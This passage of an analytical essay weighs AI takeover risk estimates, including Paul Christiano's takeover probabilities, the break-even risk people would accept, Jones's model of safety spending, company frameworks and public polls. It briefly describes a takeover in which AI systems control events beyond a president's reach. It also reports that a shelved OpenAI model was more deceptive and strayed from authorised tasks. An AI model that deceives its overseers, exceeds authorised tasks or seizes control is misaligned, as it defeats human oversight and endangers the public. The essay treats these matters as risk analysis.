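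Some recent warnings are more urgent. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, lectured in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would control events on Earth and even a president could not stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer after whom the lectures are named, also spoke, and Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, calls both men's messages chilling.

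Christiano has given several numbers, which measure different things:

- about a 10% chance of a takeover in the next year, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*
- nearly 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026)
- a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

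The last figure is about what AI could do, not what it will do. None of the three is an estimate of extinction.

If there were a 10% chance of an AI takeover in the next year, and a takeover gave each person an even chance of dying, each person's risk of death from it would be 5%, which is 500 times the British limit for the public. Even if Christiano's estimate were 100 times too high, the risk would still exceed the limit.

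Christiano's 50% is much closer to the break-even risks. At a 3% discount rate, the break-even probability of a takeover is 44% if it would certainly kill everyone and 61% if there is an even chance that it would. Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, and he doesn't treat his figure as a reason to accept the risk.

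### The risk a person would accept

People often confuse how dangerous they think something is with how much danger they would accept. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%.

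This is a break-even risk when the reward is knowledge. A person might accept a different risk for a cure for ageing, and Aaronson doesn't say what risk he would accept for that.

Some readers took the 2% as Aaronson's estimate of the danger. He corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), but then gave a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it was about as likely, or more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured continuing with extreme caution.

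One reader of the first post thought nobody could reasonably put the risk of catastrophe below about 30%. If that reader is right, Aaronson's own Faust parameter implies that he should oppose the technology. He and the reader may disagree only about how large the risk is, not about how much risk is worth taking.

### How much is it worth paying to reduce the risk?

People can pay to make a dangerous technology safer instead of accepting the danger or giving the technology up. In his 2025 paper on spending, Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of a year's output, partly because people stayed at home to avoid a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the $85,000 that the American economy produces per person in a year. If the money removed the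 whole risk, that would justify spending about 5% of output a year for 20 years.

In the main case of Jones's model, AI poses a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of its output every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across millions of simulations with different assumptions, the best share averages 8.1%, though in a third of them it is zero. These results give no weight to future generations.

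The 15.8% looks too high given the value Jones places on a life. Spending that much for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, while lowering a risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The model seems to include the safety benefit from ten years of spending but the lost consumption from only one. If both covered ten years, the first dollar would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety, so spending nothing would be best in the main case.

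Jones's broader point is stronger if the risk is higher. At a 5% risk, the first dollar buys about $2 worth of safety. Spending would also pass the British test at a 1% risk, where the first dollar buys 40 cents' worth of safety, because a disproportion factor of 10 would raise that value to $4.

### Do AI companies have a numerical limit?

The Manhattan Project may have had a numerical limit on the risk of global catastrophe it would accept. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, its physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth were more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculations, later said the reaction was impossible, not just improbable. Compton's limit may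 therefore have played no part in the decision, but it is about 7,000 times lower than Aaronson's 2%.

AI companies' safety frameworks list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards a company should have before it releases a model with those abilities. OpenAI's April 2025 framework counts thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as severe harm. But neither that framework nor the ones Anthropic and Google published that year set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

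The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026, also focuses on procedures. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The commitments require companies to check their systems but set no limit on acceptable risk.

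A company can refuse a risk without putting a number on it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

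This resembles a failed inspection more than an expected-value calculation, because OpenAI didn't have to estimate the probability of catastrophe or weigh it against the benefits of release. A pass-fail standard is easier to apply when the odds are unknown, but the public can't tell from it how much risk the company would accept from a model that passed.

### Worry is not the same as refusal

Polls show that many Americans are worried about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) and found more negative than positive views in each. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

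None of these results measures the risk people would accept for longer lives. Someone who thinks the danger is 10% may be very concerned and still be willing to accept 30%, while someone who thinks it is only 0.1% may refuse it. Someone who says AI is developing too fast may still want the same technology a few years later, which is often the best choice under Bostrom's formula.

The 2025 statement calling for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence comes closer to a decision, but the people who chose to sign it don't represent the public. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, also published a poll of 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development.

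Those answers suggest a break-even risk close to zero, but people might answer a more specific question differently. Those who ask for proof of safety may not expect to give anything up for it. A better survey would describe what people stand to gain and what would probably happen without the technology, then ask whether they would accept a given risk of catastrophe, with the risk varying between groups. It would also describe the risk to some people as a chance of death and to others as a chance of survival, since this difference in wording changed many people's choices about lung cancer treatment.
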